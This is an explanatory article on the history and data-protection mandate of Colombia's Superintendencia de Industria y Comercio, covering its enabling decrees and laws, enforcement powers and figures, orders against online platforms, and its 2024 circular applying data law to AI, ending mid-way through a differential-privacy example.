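# Colombia's Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio: its history and its mandate over personal data

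## How a trade regulator became the data protection authority, 1968–2012

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), or Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, is an agency of Colombia's national government. It enforces competition and consumer law, grants patents, and registers trademarks. As the country's data protection authority, it also supervises how others use information about people. It gained that role through a law on credit data in 2008 and a general law in 2012. Colombia still had no general statute on artificial intelligence in December 2026, and the SIC relies on the 2012 law when it acts on algorithms.

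In Colombian law, a superintendency is a specialised agency inside the executive branch that supervises private activity in a given field. The Superintendencia Financiera, for instance, supervises banks and other financial firms.

### A ministry's supervisor

*Decreto 2974 de 1968* (1968), issued by the President on 3 December 1968, turned the Ministry of Fomento into a Ministry of Economic Development and moved its supervisory work into a new superintendency, the SIC. The SIC handled patents and trademarks, chambers of commerce, product standards, the rules for merchants and travelling salesmen, and quotas that made industry buy domestic raw materials, but nothing that concerned information about people. The superintendent was a "direct agent" of the President, who could appoint and dismiss him at will. He had to follow the ministry's policy in running the agency and needed the minister's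 approval even to appoint staff.

A second decree did more to shape the agency that later took on personal data. On 30 December 1992 the Presidente de la República de Colombia, in *Decreto 2153 de 1992* (1992), kept the SIC under the ministry but defined it as a technical body with administrative, financial and budgetary autonomy. It now had deputy superintendents for competition, industrial property and consumer protection. It could demand books and papers, inspect premises, question witnesses under oath and instruct firms on how to comply with the law. These powers could be applied to almost any subject, and the list of functions ended with an open clause that let Congress add new ones by law. Legislators looking for a body to supervise data files therefore had an existing agency with investigators, procedures and room for another deputy superintendent.

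### Habeas data and the credit law of 2008

The right to data protection comes from Article 15 of the Constitution, which gives everyone the right to "know, update and rectify" information about them in data banks and in the files of public and private bodies (quoted in Remolina Angarita, 2011). Colombians call this right habeas data, by analogy with habeas corpus. *Concepto 11 033608*, a legal opinion by the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, cites a 2003 Constitutional Court judgment that the right is undoubtedly fundamental because it appears in the Constitution's chapter on fundamental rights.

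In *Sentencia C-748/11* (2011), the Corte Constitucional recounted how its view of habeas data had changed. It first treated the right as a guarantee of privacy, while a second line of cases tied it to the free development of one's personality. From 1995 a third view took hold, that habeas data is a right of its own with control over one's information at its core. The right lets people see, add to, update and correct their records. They can also have data removed because someone is misusing it or simply because they wish it, subject to legal exceptions.

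Because the right is fundamental, Congress can regulate its essential elements only by statutory law. Such a law needs an absolute majority, must pass through Congress within a single legislative year, and goes to the Constitutional Court for review before the President signs it. In April 2008 the Court sent the credit-data bill back because the House of Representatives had not properly announced a vote, and it did not rule on the corrected text until that October.

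The Congreso de la República's *Ley Estatutaria 1266 de 2008* (2008), dated 31 December, regulates the parties that report, collect and consult payment records. A *source*, such as a shop or a telephone company, reports that a customer has paid late. An *operator*, or credit bureau, collects the reports, and a *user*, such as a lender, consults them. The *data subject* is the person or company that the record concerns. As originally enacted, the law required a source to warn the debtor and wait 20 days before reporting a default, and required the operator to withdraw the record four years after payment. A lender could not refuse credit solely because of a negative report. Article 6 required consent for private and semi-private data but exempted credit and commercial data, though Article 8 still required sources to keep proof of authorization wherever authorization was necessary.

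The law's text covered all personal data in any data bank, but the Corte Constitucional held in *Sentencia C-1011/08* (2008) that it was only a "partial regulation" of habeas data, limited to financial and commercial information used to calculate credit risk. Medical records, school files and shops' customer lists kept their constitutional protection, but no general statute set minimum standards for them.

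Under Article 17, the SIC oversees sources, operators and users, except for firms already supervised by the Superintendencia Financiera, which oversees those firms itself and imposes any penalties. The Superintendencia Financiera therefore oversees a bank that reports a late loan, while the SIC oversees a telephone company that reports an unpaid bill. Each agency may issue instructions, order outside audits of computer systems, have data corrected or withdrawn, and open investigations.

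In 2008 the Corte Constitucional accepted this arrangement on the condition that both superintendencies supervise with independence and autonomy. It reasoned that the state has a duty to intervene in the economy, and that agencies with technical knowledge of a sector are suited to regulate data handling there and impose penalties. The bill had left credit bureaus to check that a foreign country's law gave enough protection before they sent data there without consent. The Court required the bureaus to use criteria set by the two agencies when making that check.

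The agencies had until the end of June 2009, six months, to take over these functions. At first the SIC had no separate office for them. *Decreto 1687 de 2010* (Presidente de la República de Colombia, 2010), which revised the agency's functions in May 2010, listed the supervision of credit data among the Superintendent's own duties. Its clauses on policy advice and on instructions to firms named consumer protection, competition and industrial property, but included data only under "other areas".

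### The ruling, the decree and the general law

Congress then passed a bill to fill the gap. The Corte Constitucional ruled on the bill in decision C-748 on 6 October 2011, according to its notice of the decision, *Expediente PE-032* (2011). The Court distinguished two models of data protection abroad. In the centralised model, which it associated with Europe, one independent authority applies common principles to all personal data. In the sectoral model, each kind of data has its own rules and supervisor. The Court concluded that Colombia was moving to a hybrid, with a general law and the credit law as a special regime under it. It struck out three articles, on criminal-record certificates and intelligence files, because they had entered the bill too late to receive all the required debates.

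Article 19 of the bill named the SIC as the authority that would ensure, "through a Delegation for the Protection of Personal Data", that the processing of personal data respected the law. The government would have six months from the law's entry into force to create the office of a deputy superintendent for this purpose. Data covered by Law 1266 would stay under that law's supervisory rules, so the SIC would continue to share supervision with the Superintendencia Financiera.

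On 23 December 2011, eleven weeks after the ruling, the government restructured the SIC through the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo's *Decreto 4886 de 2011* (2011). Article 2 lists the office of a Deputy Superintendent for the Protection of Personal Data, with a directorate of investigation beneath it. Under Article 29, the decree took effect on publication, on 26 December. The Delegation therefore existed in law almost ten months before the statute that ordered its creation, the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012), the general data protection law dated 17 October 2012.

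Under the decree's original wording, the directorate could supervise and investigate only the parties to the credit-data chain during those months, and it had to leave financial firms to the Superintendencia Financiera. Yet the Ministerio de Comercio, Industria y Turismo also gave it functions with no counterpart in Law 1266: temporarily blocking data when a fundamental right was at risk, declaring international transfers compliant, and running a national register of databases. The most likely explanation is that the drafters had the pending bill in mind, although they relied on the President's ordinary power to restructure agencies as their legal authority. The decree left the staffing plan to a later act, so it does not establish when the office began work.

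### Independence inside the executive

A data protection authority has to supervise the state as well as companies, because tax offices and public hospitals hold some of the most revealing files in any country. An agency that depends on the President may hesitate to act against other parts of the government. In 2011 the Corte Constitucional wrote that habeas data needs an administrative body that controls both public and private parties and can set policy "without political interference".

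Foreign and international models supported the same conclusion. The Court cited United Nations guidelines of 1990, which call for an impartial and technically competent authority, and the European directive of 1995, which requires authorities to act with "complete independence". It also cited Argentina, which had placed its data protection office within the Ministry of Justice, and Uruguay, which had placed its own in an agency under the Presidency. The Court noted that such standards did not bind Colombia. They still mattered because one aim of the bill was for other countries to recognise Colombia's data protection as adequate, which would help its trade.

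No intervener the Court recorded on Article 19 asked it to reject the SIC outright. The President's legal secretariat defended the choice, calling it highly convenient to concentrate the administrative powers in one agency. The Defensoría del Pueblo, the national ombudsman, asked the Court to approve the article only on condition that the authority act independently, especially because supervision remained divided between two agencies.

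The Court accepted that condition and repeated its 2008 reasons for accepting the SIC. Superintendencies belong to the executive and depend on the President, but the law makes them technical bodies with autonomy over their administration and budget, and Article 209 of the Constitution obliges them to act with impartiality, equality and openness. The Court also cited the planned Delegation, a specialised office that would handle only data protection, and told the government to staff it with people who had technical knowledge and belonged to the agency's career civil service.

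This answer to the objection is incomplete. Article 209 governs administrative work in general, including that of ministries, so it cannot distinguish an independent authority. Budgetary autonomy is a stronger safeguard, but the same ruling weakened it somewhat. The Court held that the SIC could not keep its data protection fines to fund its operations, because the Constitution forbids earmarked revenue. This removes a financial motive for fining but leaves the work dependent on the national budget. Having a specialised office protects data work from neglect in an agency with many other duties, but does little to protect the office from those above it. Under the 2011 decree, the deputy advises and reports to the Superintendent.

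The larger omission is that nothing in the Court's examination of Article 19 gives the Superintendent or the deputy a fixed term, limits the grounds for dismissal or forbids instructions from the government. Yet a footnote to the ruling quotes the Argentine statute, under which the director serves four years and takes no instructions. The career-service requirement does not clearly provide these protections either. The 1992 decree had let only the President choose and remove deputy superintendents. That provision lapsed in 2009, but since 2022 the rules on the Superintendent's office have again barred the Superintendent from making appointments that "correspond to other authorities".

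The Court spoke of independence "from the persons who process these data". Its reasons for considering the SIC independent are fairly convincing when those persons are banks, shops and online platforms, because the SIC has no stake in their business and has legal powers over them. With respect to the government, the Court's reasons give the SIC a duty to be independent but no mechanism to secure that independence. A person could invoke the Court's condition to challenge a decision made under political pressure, but would first have to prove the pressure. How far the agency's conduct stays the same when the Superintendent changes, as happened in 2026, depends on practice.

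### The terms of the 2012 law

Law 1581 used different terms from the credit law. The Corte Constitucional described personal data as data that concern a natural person and allow others to identify that person, alone or combined with other data. The *controller* (*responsable*) decides the purposes and essential means of the processing. The *processor* (*encargado*) handles the data on the controller's behalf. A shop that keeps a customer list is a controller, and the firm that stores the list for it is a processor. The roles depend on conduct, so a processor that begins to decide what the data are for becomes a controller too. The Court held that when nobody can tell the two apart, both are jointly responsible to the data subject.

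*Authorization* is the data subject's consent, and it has to meet three tests. It must be prior, so the controller obtains it before the data enter the file. It must be express, which the Court took to mean unequivocal. And it must be informed, so that the person understands what will follow from it. The controller asks for it and keeps the proof, while the processor must check that it exists and what it covers. The law dispenses with authorization in listed cases:

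- a public body needs the information for its legal functions, or a court orders its release;
- the data are public or belong to the civil registry;
- there is a medical or health emergency;
- the law permits the processing for historical, statistical or scientific ends.

*Sensitive data*, such as health and biometric data, are data that affect a person's privacy or could lead to discrimination if misused. The usual rule is reversed for these data, so processing them is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as when medical care requires it. Anyone who relies on an exception has greater responsibility than usual, and the Court expected penalties to reflect that.

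The law also sets out principles that apply to all processing and do not refer to any particular technology. The principle of legality requires processing to comply with the law, and the principle of freedom requires consent. Under the principle of purpose, a controller may use data only for purposes it has told the person about, and may not pass a processor more data than the authorization covers. The remaining principles require that data be accurate, that people be able to find out what a file holds about them, that access be restricted, and that those who handle data keep it secure and confidential.

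The principles can require conduct that the SIC cannot punish a controller or processor for omitting. When a data subject claims protection, the Corte Constitucional treated the law's lists of controllers' and processors' duties as open, so a person can demand conduct that the right requires even if the lists omit it. For administrative penalties, the court treated the lists as closed, so the SIC may punish a controller or processor only for breaching a duty set out in the law.

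## How the Delegation investigates and punishes

The Delegation has three powers under the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley Estatutaria 1581 de 2012* (2012). It can issue *instructions* on how controllers and processors should make their operations comply with the law, and these can cover a whole industry before anyone complains. It can give *corrective orders* to fix a particular situation, for example to let a person see, correct or delete a record. It can also impose *sanctions* on a controller or processor that has broken the law.

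Instructions also widen what the SIC can punish. It may sanction a company only for breaching a duty listed in the law, but those duties include following the SIC's instructions and requests, under Article 17 for controllers and Article 18 for processors. The SIC can therefore order a company to take a specific step to meet a broad principle such as security, and punish it for failing to do so. Article 21 limits instructions to measures necessary for compliance with the law, so the SIC cannot use them to impose unrelated duties.

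The other functions in Article 21 mostly support these powers. Three of them had already appeared in the 2011 decree: temporary blocking of data, rulings on international transfers and the national register of databases. The SIC may also demand information, and may ask foreign bodies for help when processing abroad affects data subjects. It teaches people about their rights and recommends changes to the rules as technology develops.

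### From a claim to a court case

A person who wants a company to delete their telephone number from a marketing list must first send the company a claim (*reclamo*) that identifies them, describes the facts and attaches any documents they rely on. If something is missing, the company has five days to ask for it, and the claim lapses if the person does not supply it within two months. Once the claim is complete, the company has two working days to mark the record "claim in progress" and 15 working days to answer. It may take up to eight more working days if it explains the delay and says when it will answer. For a request to see one's data, the limit is ten working days, extendable by five.

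Article 16 bars data subjects from complaining to the SIC before going through this procedure. The rule spares the agency disputes that companies would have settled themselves, but it does little for people who do not know that a company holds their data. The SIC can partly make up for this by opening investigations on its own initiative, since Article 16 restricts only data subjects.

A company that ignores a claim commits a separate breach. DataGuidance, a privacy-law information service, describes a case against Emermédica, which had not answered a data deletion request from someone who wanted to stop receiving commercial messages and calls. The SIC found that Emermédica committed violations by failing to reply and by failing to tell the person that the request was incomplete and the answer late.

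If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the person can complain to the SIC. The Delegation originally had one directorate, for investigations, until a presidential decree, *Decreto 092 de 2022*, added a Directorate of Habeas Data. The new directorate handles complaints from people who want their own data put right, and can order the company to delete the number. If the company disobeys, or seems to have broken the law more generally, the new directorate passes the file to the Directorate of Investigations, which inspects premises, gathers evidence, receives reports of security failures and imposes sanctions.

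In principle, this division lets a person obtain a correction without waiting for a punishment case to end, but the correction may still be slow. In the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución Número 76628 de 2025* (2025), the director of Habeas Data issued a corrective order on 30 September 2025, almost 20 months after the request of 8 February 2024 that prompted it.

Punishment can take much longer, even when nobody contests it. The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución Número 16851 de 2024* (2024) concerns a non-profit foundation in the social security field. The SIC first asked it for information in June 2019. In April 2021 it ordered the foundation to register its databases and to adopt four internal policies and manuals, or prove that it already had them. The foundation missed the deadline of 21 June 2021, but the Directorate of Investigations did not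 charge it until 30 October 2023, and then only with failing to obey the SIC.

The case moved quickly after the charges. The foundation had 15 working days to submit a defence and offer evidence, but did neither. In March 2024 the directorate closed the evidence stage and allowed ten working days for closing arguments, but the foundation submitted none. The directorate imposed the sanction on 9 April 2024. Most of the delay came from the 28 months between the missed deadline and the charges, when the directorate only had to establish that the foundation had not complied.

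A company can ask the directorate to reconsider its decision (*reposición*) or appeal to the deputy superintendent (*apelación*), who also draws up the Delegation's policies and strategies. The first review from outside the agency comes in court, where the company can ask judges to annul or reduce the sanction. In one case published by the Rama Judicial, Colombia's judiciary, a party that the SIC had fined under the credit law asked the court to annul the fine or, failing that, reduce it to 5.5 million pesos, or 0.5% of the maximum.

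### Sanctions under the two laws

Article 23 of the general law resembles Article 18 of the credit law, which Congress passed four years earlier, but it sets a higher maximum fine and has different rules on closure.

| | General law (Law 1581) | Credit law (Law 1266) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 2,000 monthly minimum wages | 1,500 monthly minimum wages |
| Suspension | Up to six months; the decision must state the corrections needed | Up to six months, for serious breaches or for disobeying orders to correct them |
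| Closure after suspension | Temporary closure if the company has not made the corrections | Closure if the data bank has not made the corrections |
| Immediate and permanent closure | Operations that process sensitive data | Data banks that handle prohibited data |
| Authority | SIC | SIC or Superintendencia Financiera |

Under both laws, the authority can fine individuals as well as institutions, and can do so repeatedly while the breach continues. Permanent closure under Law 1581, which the SIC later used against the iris-scanning project World, applies to the operation that handles sensitive data, not necessarily to the whole company. Selling personal data without authorization or misusing it can also be a crime, with a prison term of 48 to 96 months according to Holland & Knight's *Sale of Personal Data Without Authorization Could Generate Fines* (2025).

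Article 24 lists the criteria for setting a sanction:

- the extent of the harm or danger;
- any economic benefit to the offender or others;
- repetition of the offence;
- obstruction of the SIC's investigation;
- refusal to obey its orders;
- an express admission before the SIC imposes the sanction.

The credit law's list is almost the same. Neither list includes the company's size or revenue. The closest factor is economic benefit, but a large company may gain little from a breach that harms many people.

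### What the maximum fine amounts to

At the 2026 minimum wage of 1,750,905 pesos a month, 2,000 wages come to about 3,502 million pesos, or $875,000 at 4,000 pesos to the dollar. The maximum under the credit law would be 2,626 million pesos, or about $657,000.

These figures are probably too high, because later law changed the unit. Law 2294 of 2023, the National Development Plan, required agencies to convert fines expressed in minimum wages into *unidades de valor básico*, a unit that follows inflation. In the foundation's case, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio quoted the limit of 2,000 wages and cited case law on the precedence of development-plan laws over other laws. It had reason to argue this because Law 1581 is a statutory law, which Congress passes by a more demanding procedure. Legal commentary, including the 2025 article by Holland & Knight, still gives the limit in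 minimum wages.

The minimum wage has risen faster than prices since 2023, so conversion lowers the ceiling. Two thousand minimum wages were worth 2,320 million pesos in 2023. The current ceiling under Law 1581 should therefore be between that amount and 3,502 million pesos, or roughly $580,000 to $875,000.

A fine of $875,000 could ruin a small firm. For a company with assets of 5,000 million pesos ($1.25 million), it would equal more than half of those assets. The grading criteria make such a fine unlikely for a minor breach, but the law sets no lower maximum for small businesses. A multinational with annual revenue of $100 billion takes in the same amount in less than five minutes. The European Union's general data protection law avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. In Colombia, repeated fines or an order to suspend or close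 a profitable operation could harm a very large company more than a single fine.

### Why the SIC cannot fine public bodies

The sanctions in Article 23 apply only to private persons. If the SIC suspects that a ministry or a public hospital has broken the law, it must send the case to the Procuraduría General de la Nación, the office that investigates misconduct by public officials. This rule keeps disciplinary power with the body the Constitution assigns it to. The Procuraduría can discipline the officials responsible, but Law 1581 does not authorise anyone to fine the institution.

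The SIC still supervises public bodies despite this exclusion. Law 1581 covers both public and private databases, and the SIC can investigate a public hospital and order it to correct a patient's record. If the hospital ignores the order, however, the SIC cannot penalize it directly. In cases against the state, the SIC must therefore rely on persuasion and on another institution's willingness to act, which makes its lack of formal protection from the government matter more. Article 18 of the credit law contains no equivalent exclusion.

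### Demonstrated accountability and the register

If the SIC only responded to complaints, most data processing would go unexamined. Decree 1377 of 2013, now part of a larger decree on trade and industry, therefore introduced *demonstrated accountability*, which requires controllers to be able to prove to the SIC that they have effective compliance measures in place. The measures required depend on the controller's legal nature and size, the kind of data, the type of processing and the risks to data subjects. A clinic with thousands of medical records needs stronger measures than a shop with a short list of customers.

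Besides a written policy, the decree, as quoted in the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Informe Auditorías de Gestión* (2025), requires ways of putting the policy into practice, including training, and measures consistent with the SIC's instructions. The Directorate of Investigations checks whether a company's measures are appropriate, effective and demonstrable. The SIC also takes these measures into account when it considers a sanction, which gives companies a reason to prepare before anything goes wrong. Companies may produce documents mainly for the inspector, and the requirement of effectiveness guards against this only if the SIC examines what companies do in practice.

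The agency gets some of the information it needs from the Registro Nacional de Bases de Datos, the national register of databases. Under Article 25 of Law 1581, the register is a public directory that anyone can consult for free. Those who register a database must also file their data policies, which are then binding and cannot offer less protection than the law. According to the law firm Lexir, registration is compulsory for public bodies and for companies and non-profits with assets above 100,000 tax units, which was 4,979.9 million pesos in 2025. Smaller firms don't have to register but must still obey the law.

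Registered organisations must also report twice a year, in February and August, on the claims they receive from data subjects, according to Deloitte's *Registro Nacional de Bases de Datos 2025* (2025). The SIC could use these reports to identify a company with many dissatisfied customers before those customers complain to the agency. However, the reports depend on each company's own count, and they don't cover companies with too few assets to have to register, such as a technology start-up, which can still handle a great deal of sensitive data.

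### Complaints, fines and staff

The latest official figures come from the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (2026), the handover report of Cielo Rusinque, Superintendent from February 2024 to March 2026. The SIC handled more than 132,000 data complaints in 2024 and 2025, and incoming cases grew by 44%. During Rusinque's term it opened investigations or brought charges in more than 300 cases and imposed more than 110 sanctions, with fines totalling 14,379 million pesos, or about $3.6 million.

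That is roughly one investigation for every 440 complaints. The gap is somewhat smaller than this ratio suggests, because a corrective order can resolve a complaint without an investigation, and one investigation can cover conduct that prompted many complaints. Even so, a company that mishandles one person's data is unlikely to face a fine.

The sanctions averaged about 130 million pesos, or $33,000, far below the ceiling. This average is rough because the report counts sanctions with and without fines together. Over the same period, the SIC decided 20 competition cases with fines of 115,551 million pesos, or nearly 5,800 million per case. Total fines in the average competition case therefore exceeded the maximum fine for a single data protection breach. The SIC may also never collect much of the money it imposes in fines. Across all its work, it considered 70% of the net value of the debts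 in enforced collection unlikely to be recovered.

The report gives staff numbers only for the whole SIC. In March 2026 the agency had 674 permanent posts, of which 621 were filled. It received more than 100 data complaints a year for each filled post, although most staff work on other matters and the agency also uses contractors. By the end of 2025, 422 officials had taken up posts on probation after the SIC's first merit competition in more than 25 years. In 2011 the Constitutional Court had relied on career staff as a safeguard of the Delegation's independence, but for most of the Delegation's existence the SIC did not hold the merit competitions that would have strengthened that safeguard.

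### The audit of the SIC's own data

In June 2025, the SIC's internal control office reported on how the agency protects the personal data it holds. The audit covered January 2024 to January 2025 and dealt mainly with the planning office, which serves as the SIC's data protection officer. It did not examine how the Delegation investigates companies. The auditors concluded that the process generally met its objective, but upheld nine of their eleven preliminary findings.

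Several of the auditors' findings concerned matters for which the SIC might fault a company. The auditors found that seven of the 64 contracts in the sample lacked a data protection clause, although the contractor's work involved personal data. Contract supervisors had no common method for checking compliance with existing clauses. The SIC also relied on a single contractor for the substantive work of its data protection officer, and the auditors warned that this work stopped when that person was absent.

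The auditors also reviewed 28 claims people had made to the SIC about their own data. In 13 of them, the agency took longer than the legal limit of five days to ask for missing documents. The planning office accepted this but replied that it had given its final answers within the 23 working days the law allows.

According to the office's risk records, law firms had been using the SIC's public case search to obtain people's details without authorization and contact them. The agency's system recorded 120 such incidents. The planning office rated the likelihood of the risk "very high" and its impact "catastrophic". It had tried technical changes to the search, but reported that the unauthorized access continued.

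## From orders against online platforms to the AI circular, 2019–2024

Law 1581 does not mention artificial intelligence, but the SIC applies it to AI, arguing that the law covers any handling of personal data, whatever the technology and wherever the company has its headquarters. The agency developed this argument in orders to foreign online platforms, and in August 2024 it issued a general instruction on AI, External Circular 002.

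### Orders to Facebook, Zoom and LinkedIn

The Facebook order followed the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an outside app developer allegedly passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. The SIC began investigating in early 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Must Improve Data Security, Colombia Regulator Says* (2020). On 24 January 2019 the Directorate of Investigations issued the order, Resolution 1321, to Facebook's American, Irish and Colombian companies, without imposing a fine. The order was preventive and concerned more than 31 million Colombian accounts, according to the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Superindustria ratifica que Facebook Colombia debe fortalecer medidas de seguridad* (2020).

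The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Resolución Número 12192 de 2020* (2020), which decided Facebook Inc.'s appeal, reproduces the order. Facebook had to write a security programme and test it periodically, assess how its products affected privacy, and keep those assessments ready for the Directorate. It had to stop outside developers from obtaining data about users and their friends without consent, and ensure that developers returned or deleted data when they had finished with it. An independent auditor had to certify the security measures within four months, and again every year for five years.

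Facebook Inc. argued that the SIC had no jurisdiction, because the company was domiciled in the United States and carried out no activity in Colombia. It also denied that the affair had affected any Colombian user. It complained that the SIC had publicised the order in January 2019, weeks before formally notifying the company, and had relied on press reports and foreign investigations that Facebook had no chance to dispute. It also argued that the SIC could not impose lasting measures without first completing an investigation.

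The wording of Article 21 gives some support to the argument about investigations. One clause lets the SIC investigate and, as a result, order whatever is necessary to protect habeas data. But another clause lets it issue instructions and does not mention an investigation. An order without a penalty also arguably needs fewer safeguards than a fine, though this point is weaker for a company of Facebook's size, because years of audits and product changes could easily cost more than the maximum fine.

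The SIC rejected the appeals in February and April 2020. Facebook had until 14 June 2020 to comply, almost 17 months after the original order. Bloomberg Law reported that the company risked losing access to Colombia if it didn't comply, and that it could still go to court. In April 2021 the SIC opened another investigation into the same three companies, which it announced in *Superindustria inicia investigación contra Facebook ante posibles fallas de seguridad* (2021).

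The SIC dealt with Zoom in a similar way. In April 2020 it asked the company whether security incidents on the platform had affected Colombians, and that November it issued orders in *Resolución Número 74519 de 2020*.

The LinkedIn case is closer to AI because it concerned *web scraping*, the automated copying of information from websites, which is also a common way to collect training data. In April 2021 the news site Cybernews reported the exposure of information on about 500 million LinkedIn users. The SIC questioned the company in August 2021. LinkedIn replied in February 2022 that it had no breakdown by country of all the users affected. In August 2022 the SIC asked how many Colombians were among them, and whether LinkedIn considered scraping to be unauthorised access. It had received no answer when it issued *Resolución Número 71406 de 2023* on 15 November 2023.

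LinkedIn had 12 million active users in Colombia at the start of that year, according to a Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio press release (2023). *Colombian regulatory intervention* (2023), by the law firm OlarteMoure, reported that the company had four months to strengthen its security and had to supply an independent certificate.

The Directorate of Investigations reasoned that scraping takes away people's control over their data even when anyone can view it. A scraper can combine a profile with information from elsewhere and use it for purposes the person never expected. If the person later corrects or deletes the profile, the scraper still has the old copy.

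The order placed duties on the platform that others had scraped. The SIC also held in an appeal decision, *Resolución 58834 de 2023*, that controllers and processors must follow the general data protection rules when they scrape data themselves.

### Reach over foreign companies

Article 2 of Law 1581 covers the processing of personal data in Colombian territory. It also covers controllers and processors established abroad when international rules or treaties subject them to Colombian law. The SIC relied on the territorial rule against LinkedIn. The law defines processing to include collection, and LinkedIn places cookies, small files that recognise a device and gather information about it, on the phones and computers of people in Colombia. The SIC therefore concluded that LinkedIn collects data in Colombia, wherever the company is located.

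The SIC cited a 2013 decision in which Spain's data protection agency had treated Google's cookies in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Spanish law expressly covered foreign companies that used equipment in Spain, and Article 2 has no such clause. But the SIC does not really need one. If collecting data is processing, and the collection happens on a device in Colombia, then the processing happens "in Colombian territory" in the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

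The SIC also quoted the Constitutional Court's 2011 ruling on the general law, in which the Court called extraterritorial application indispensable for protecting people who live in Colombia. This supports a broad reading of Article 2, but the Court was explaining why the law may cover some processing outside the country. It did not decide whether a cookie is enough to place a foreign company's processing in Colombia.

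The cookie argument is less useful against AI developers, because a company that scrapes Colombians' profiles from a server abroad may never place a file on their devices. The SIC would probably have to rely on its reading that Article 2 also covers data that a company collects "indirectly" in Colombia.

In 2019 the SIC ordered Facebook Colombia to help Facebook's American and Irish companies carry out the regulator's instructions. Foreign companies may not comply even when the SIC has jurisdiction over them, and a local subsidiary gives it a company it can act against in Colombia.

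### Early AI guidance and ruling T-323

Colombia's early AI guidance was mostly voluntary. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) lists several government publications, including one on a *sandbox* for privacy by design and by default in AI projects. A sandbox lets developers try out a product in a controlled setting with a regulator's guidance. *Privacy by design* means building data protection into a system from the start, and *by default* means the most protective settings apply unless the user changes them. In October 2021 the government added an ethical framework for public bodies, which recommended transparency and human control over AI decisions.

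The ruling arose from a dispute over medical charges for a boy with autism. In January 2023, an appeal judge asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers into the judgment. On 2 August 2024, the Constitutional Court held that this did not violate due process because the judge had reached and justified a decision before consulting ChatGPT.

In reviewing the rules that already applied to AI, the Court observed that Congress had drafted Laws 1266 and 1581 to be technology-neutral. They apply to data processing with any tool, manual or technological, so any AI system must comply with them.

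The Court did not need this point to decide the case, and it found that the judge had entered no personal data into ChatGPT. A later court could therefore give the passage less weight than the main holding, but it would find it hard to reach the opposite conclusion because neither law limits its scope to particular tools. The Court also wrote that the correct use of AI depends on self-regulation until Congress regulates it. The two statements are consistent if self-regulation fills gaps in the law while the data laws remain compulsory.

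The SIC had already taken the same position in the LinkedIn resolution, where it wrote that the data rules apply regardless of the technology used. It repeated that sentence almost word for word in Circular 002 and quoted the Court's passage from 19 days earlier in support.

### Circular 002 applied to a lender

External Circular 002 of 21 August 2024, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), contains ten instructions that cover both the development and the use of AI systems. They apply to controllers and processors, and to the sources, operators and users of credit data under Law 1266.

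Suppose a non-bank lender in Bogotá copies 200,000 profiles from a professional network. It matches some of them with its own repayment records and trains a model to predict which loan applicants will repay.

The lender would have trouble with authorization before it trained anything. Under the circular, information is not public data merely because the public can access it. A company that collects private, semi-private or sensitive data online needs the person's authorization, and the SIC cites its LinkedIn resolution for this rule. The lender could argue that it may use job titles without authorization, because Colombian regulations count a person's profession or trade as public data and the law does not require authorization for public data. That argument would not cover a person's contacts, private interests or trade union membership, the last of which is sensitive data. Article 4 of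 *Decreto 1377 de 2013* (2013) also limits collection to data that are relevant and adequate for the purpose.

The circular then requires a balancing test with four criteria:

- *Suitability*: the processing can achieve its aim. The profiles would have to help predict repayment.
- *Necessity*: no equally effective measure would have a milder effect on data protection.
- *Reasonableness*: the processing serves constitutional purposes. The lender could cite the Constitution's protection of economic activity.
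- *Strict proportionality*: the harm to habeas data does not outweigh the benefits.

Necessity seems the hardest of these for the lender to show. If payment histories obtained with applicants' consent predicted repayment equally well, the lender could not justify scraping. Even if it passed the test, it would still need authorization, because the circular does not offer balancing as an alternative to consent.

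If the potential harm is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, the lender must either refrain from processing the data or take precautions. Precautions could include testing the model on old applications before using it on new ones, or starting with small loans. The circular does not specify how much evidence of harm is enough to trigger the rule.

The lender also needs a system to identify, measure, control and monitor risks, with effort proportionate to the severity of the possible harm. The SIC mentions human bias, technical faults, security weaknesses and implementation mistakes as sources of risk. For instance, a model might learn that people with employment gaps repay less often, and so penalise women who stopped work to care for children.

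If the product is likely to pose a high risk to data subjects, the lender must complete and document a *privacy impact study* before it designs or develops the system. A lender that wrote the study after training could only use it to justify choices it had already made. The study must at least describe the processing in detail, evaluate and classify the specific risks to people's rights, and set out measures to prevent them. The circular does not require the lender to publish the study or send it to the SIC for approval.

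Data used in AI must be true, complete, accurate, up to date, verifiable and understandable. Scraped profiles often fall short of this standard because people exaggerate their experience, forget to update their jobs and leave out periods of unemployment. The law prohibits processing partial or misleading data, so a lender using them could not excuse errors on the grounds that its model was accurate on average.

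Security measures must prevent unauthorised access, manipulation, destruction, use and disclosure, and the authorities must be able to audit them. People may also ask at any time how the lender processes their data, including people whose profiles it copied but who never applied for a loan. If one of them demanded deletion, the lender could remove the profile from its files, but the circular does not address whether the lender must also retrain a model trained on that profile.

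### Differential privacy

The circular's preamble states that anyone analysing data to train an AI system must use mathematical techniques that prevent identification of the people who provided the data. The sixth instruction calls *differential privacy* one way to achieve privacy by design and by default. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Novedades en lineamientos de IA y el tratamiento de datos* (2024), describes the use of such techniques as a recommendation. The circular could also be read more strictly, as requiring some technique but letting the company choose which. However, the compulsory wording comes before the numbered instructions, so a company could dispute whether it is an instruction.

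In a footnote, the SIC quotes the mathematician Valérie Gauthier on two versions of differential privacy. In the central version, a trusted body holds the real data and answers questions about them without revealing information about individuals. In the local version, each person adds random noise to their own data, so nobody else needs to know the true values.

*Randomized response*, a survey method, is a simple case of the local version. Suppose the lender asks 1,000 people whether they have missed a loan payment in the past year. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss.

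If the true share of people who missed a payment is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is:

0.5*p* + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5*p* + 0.25

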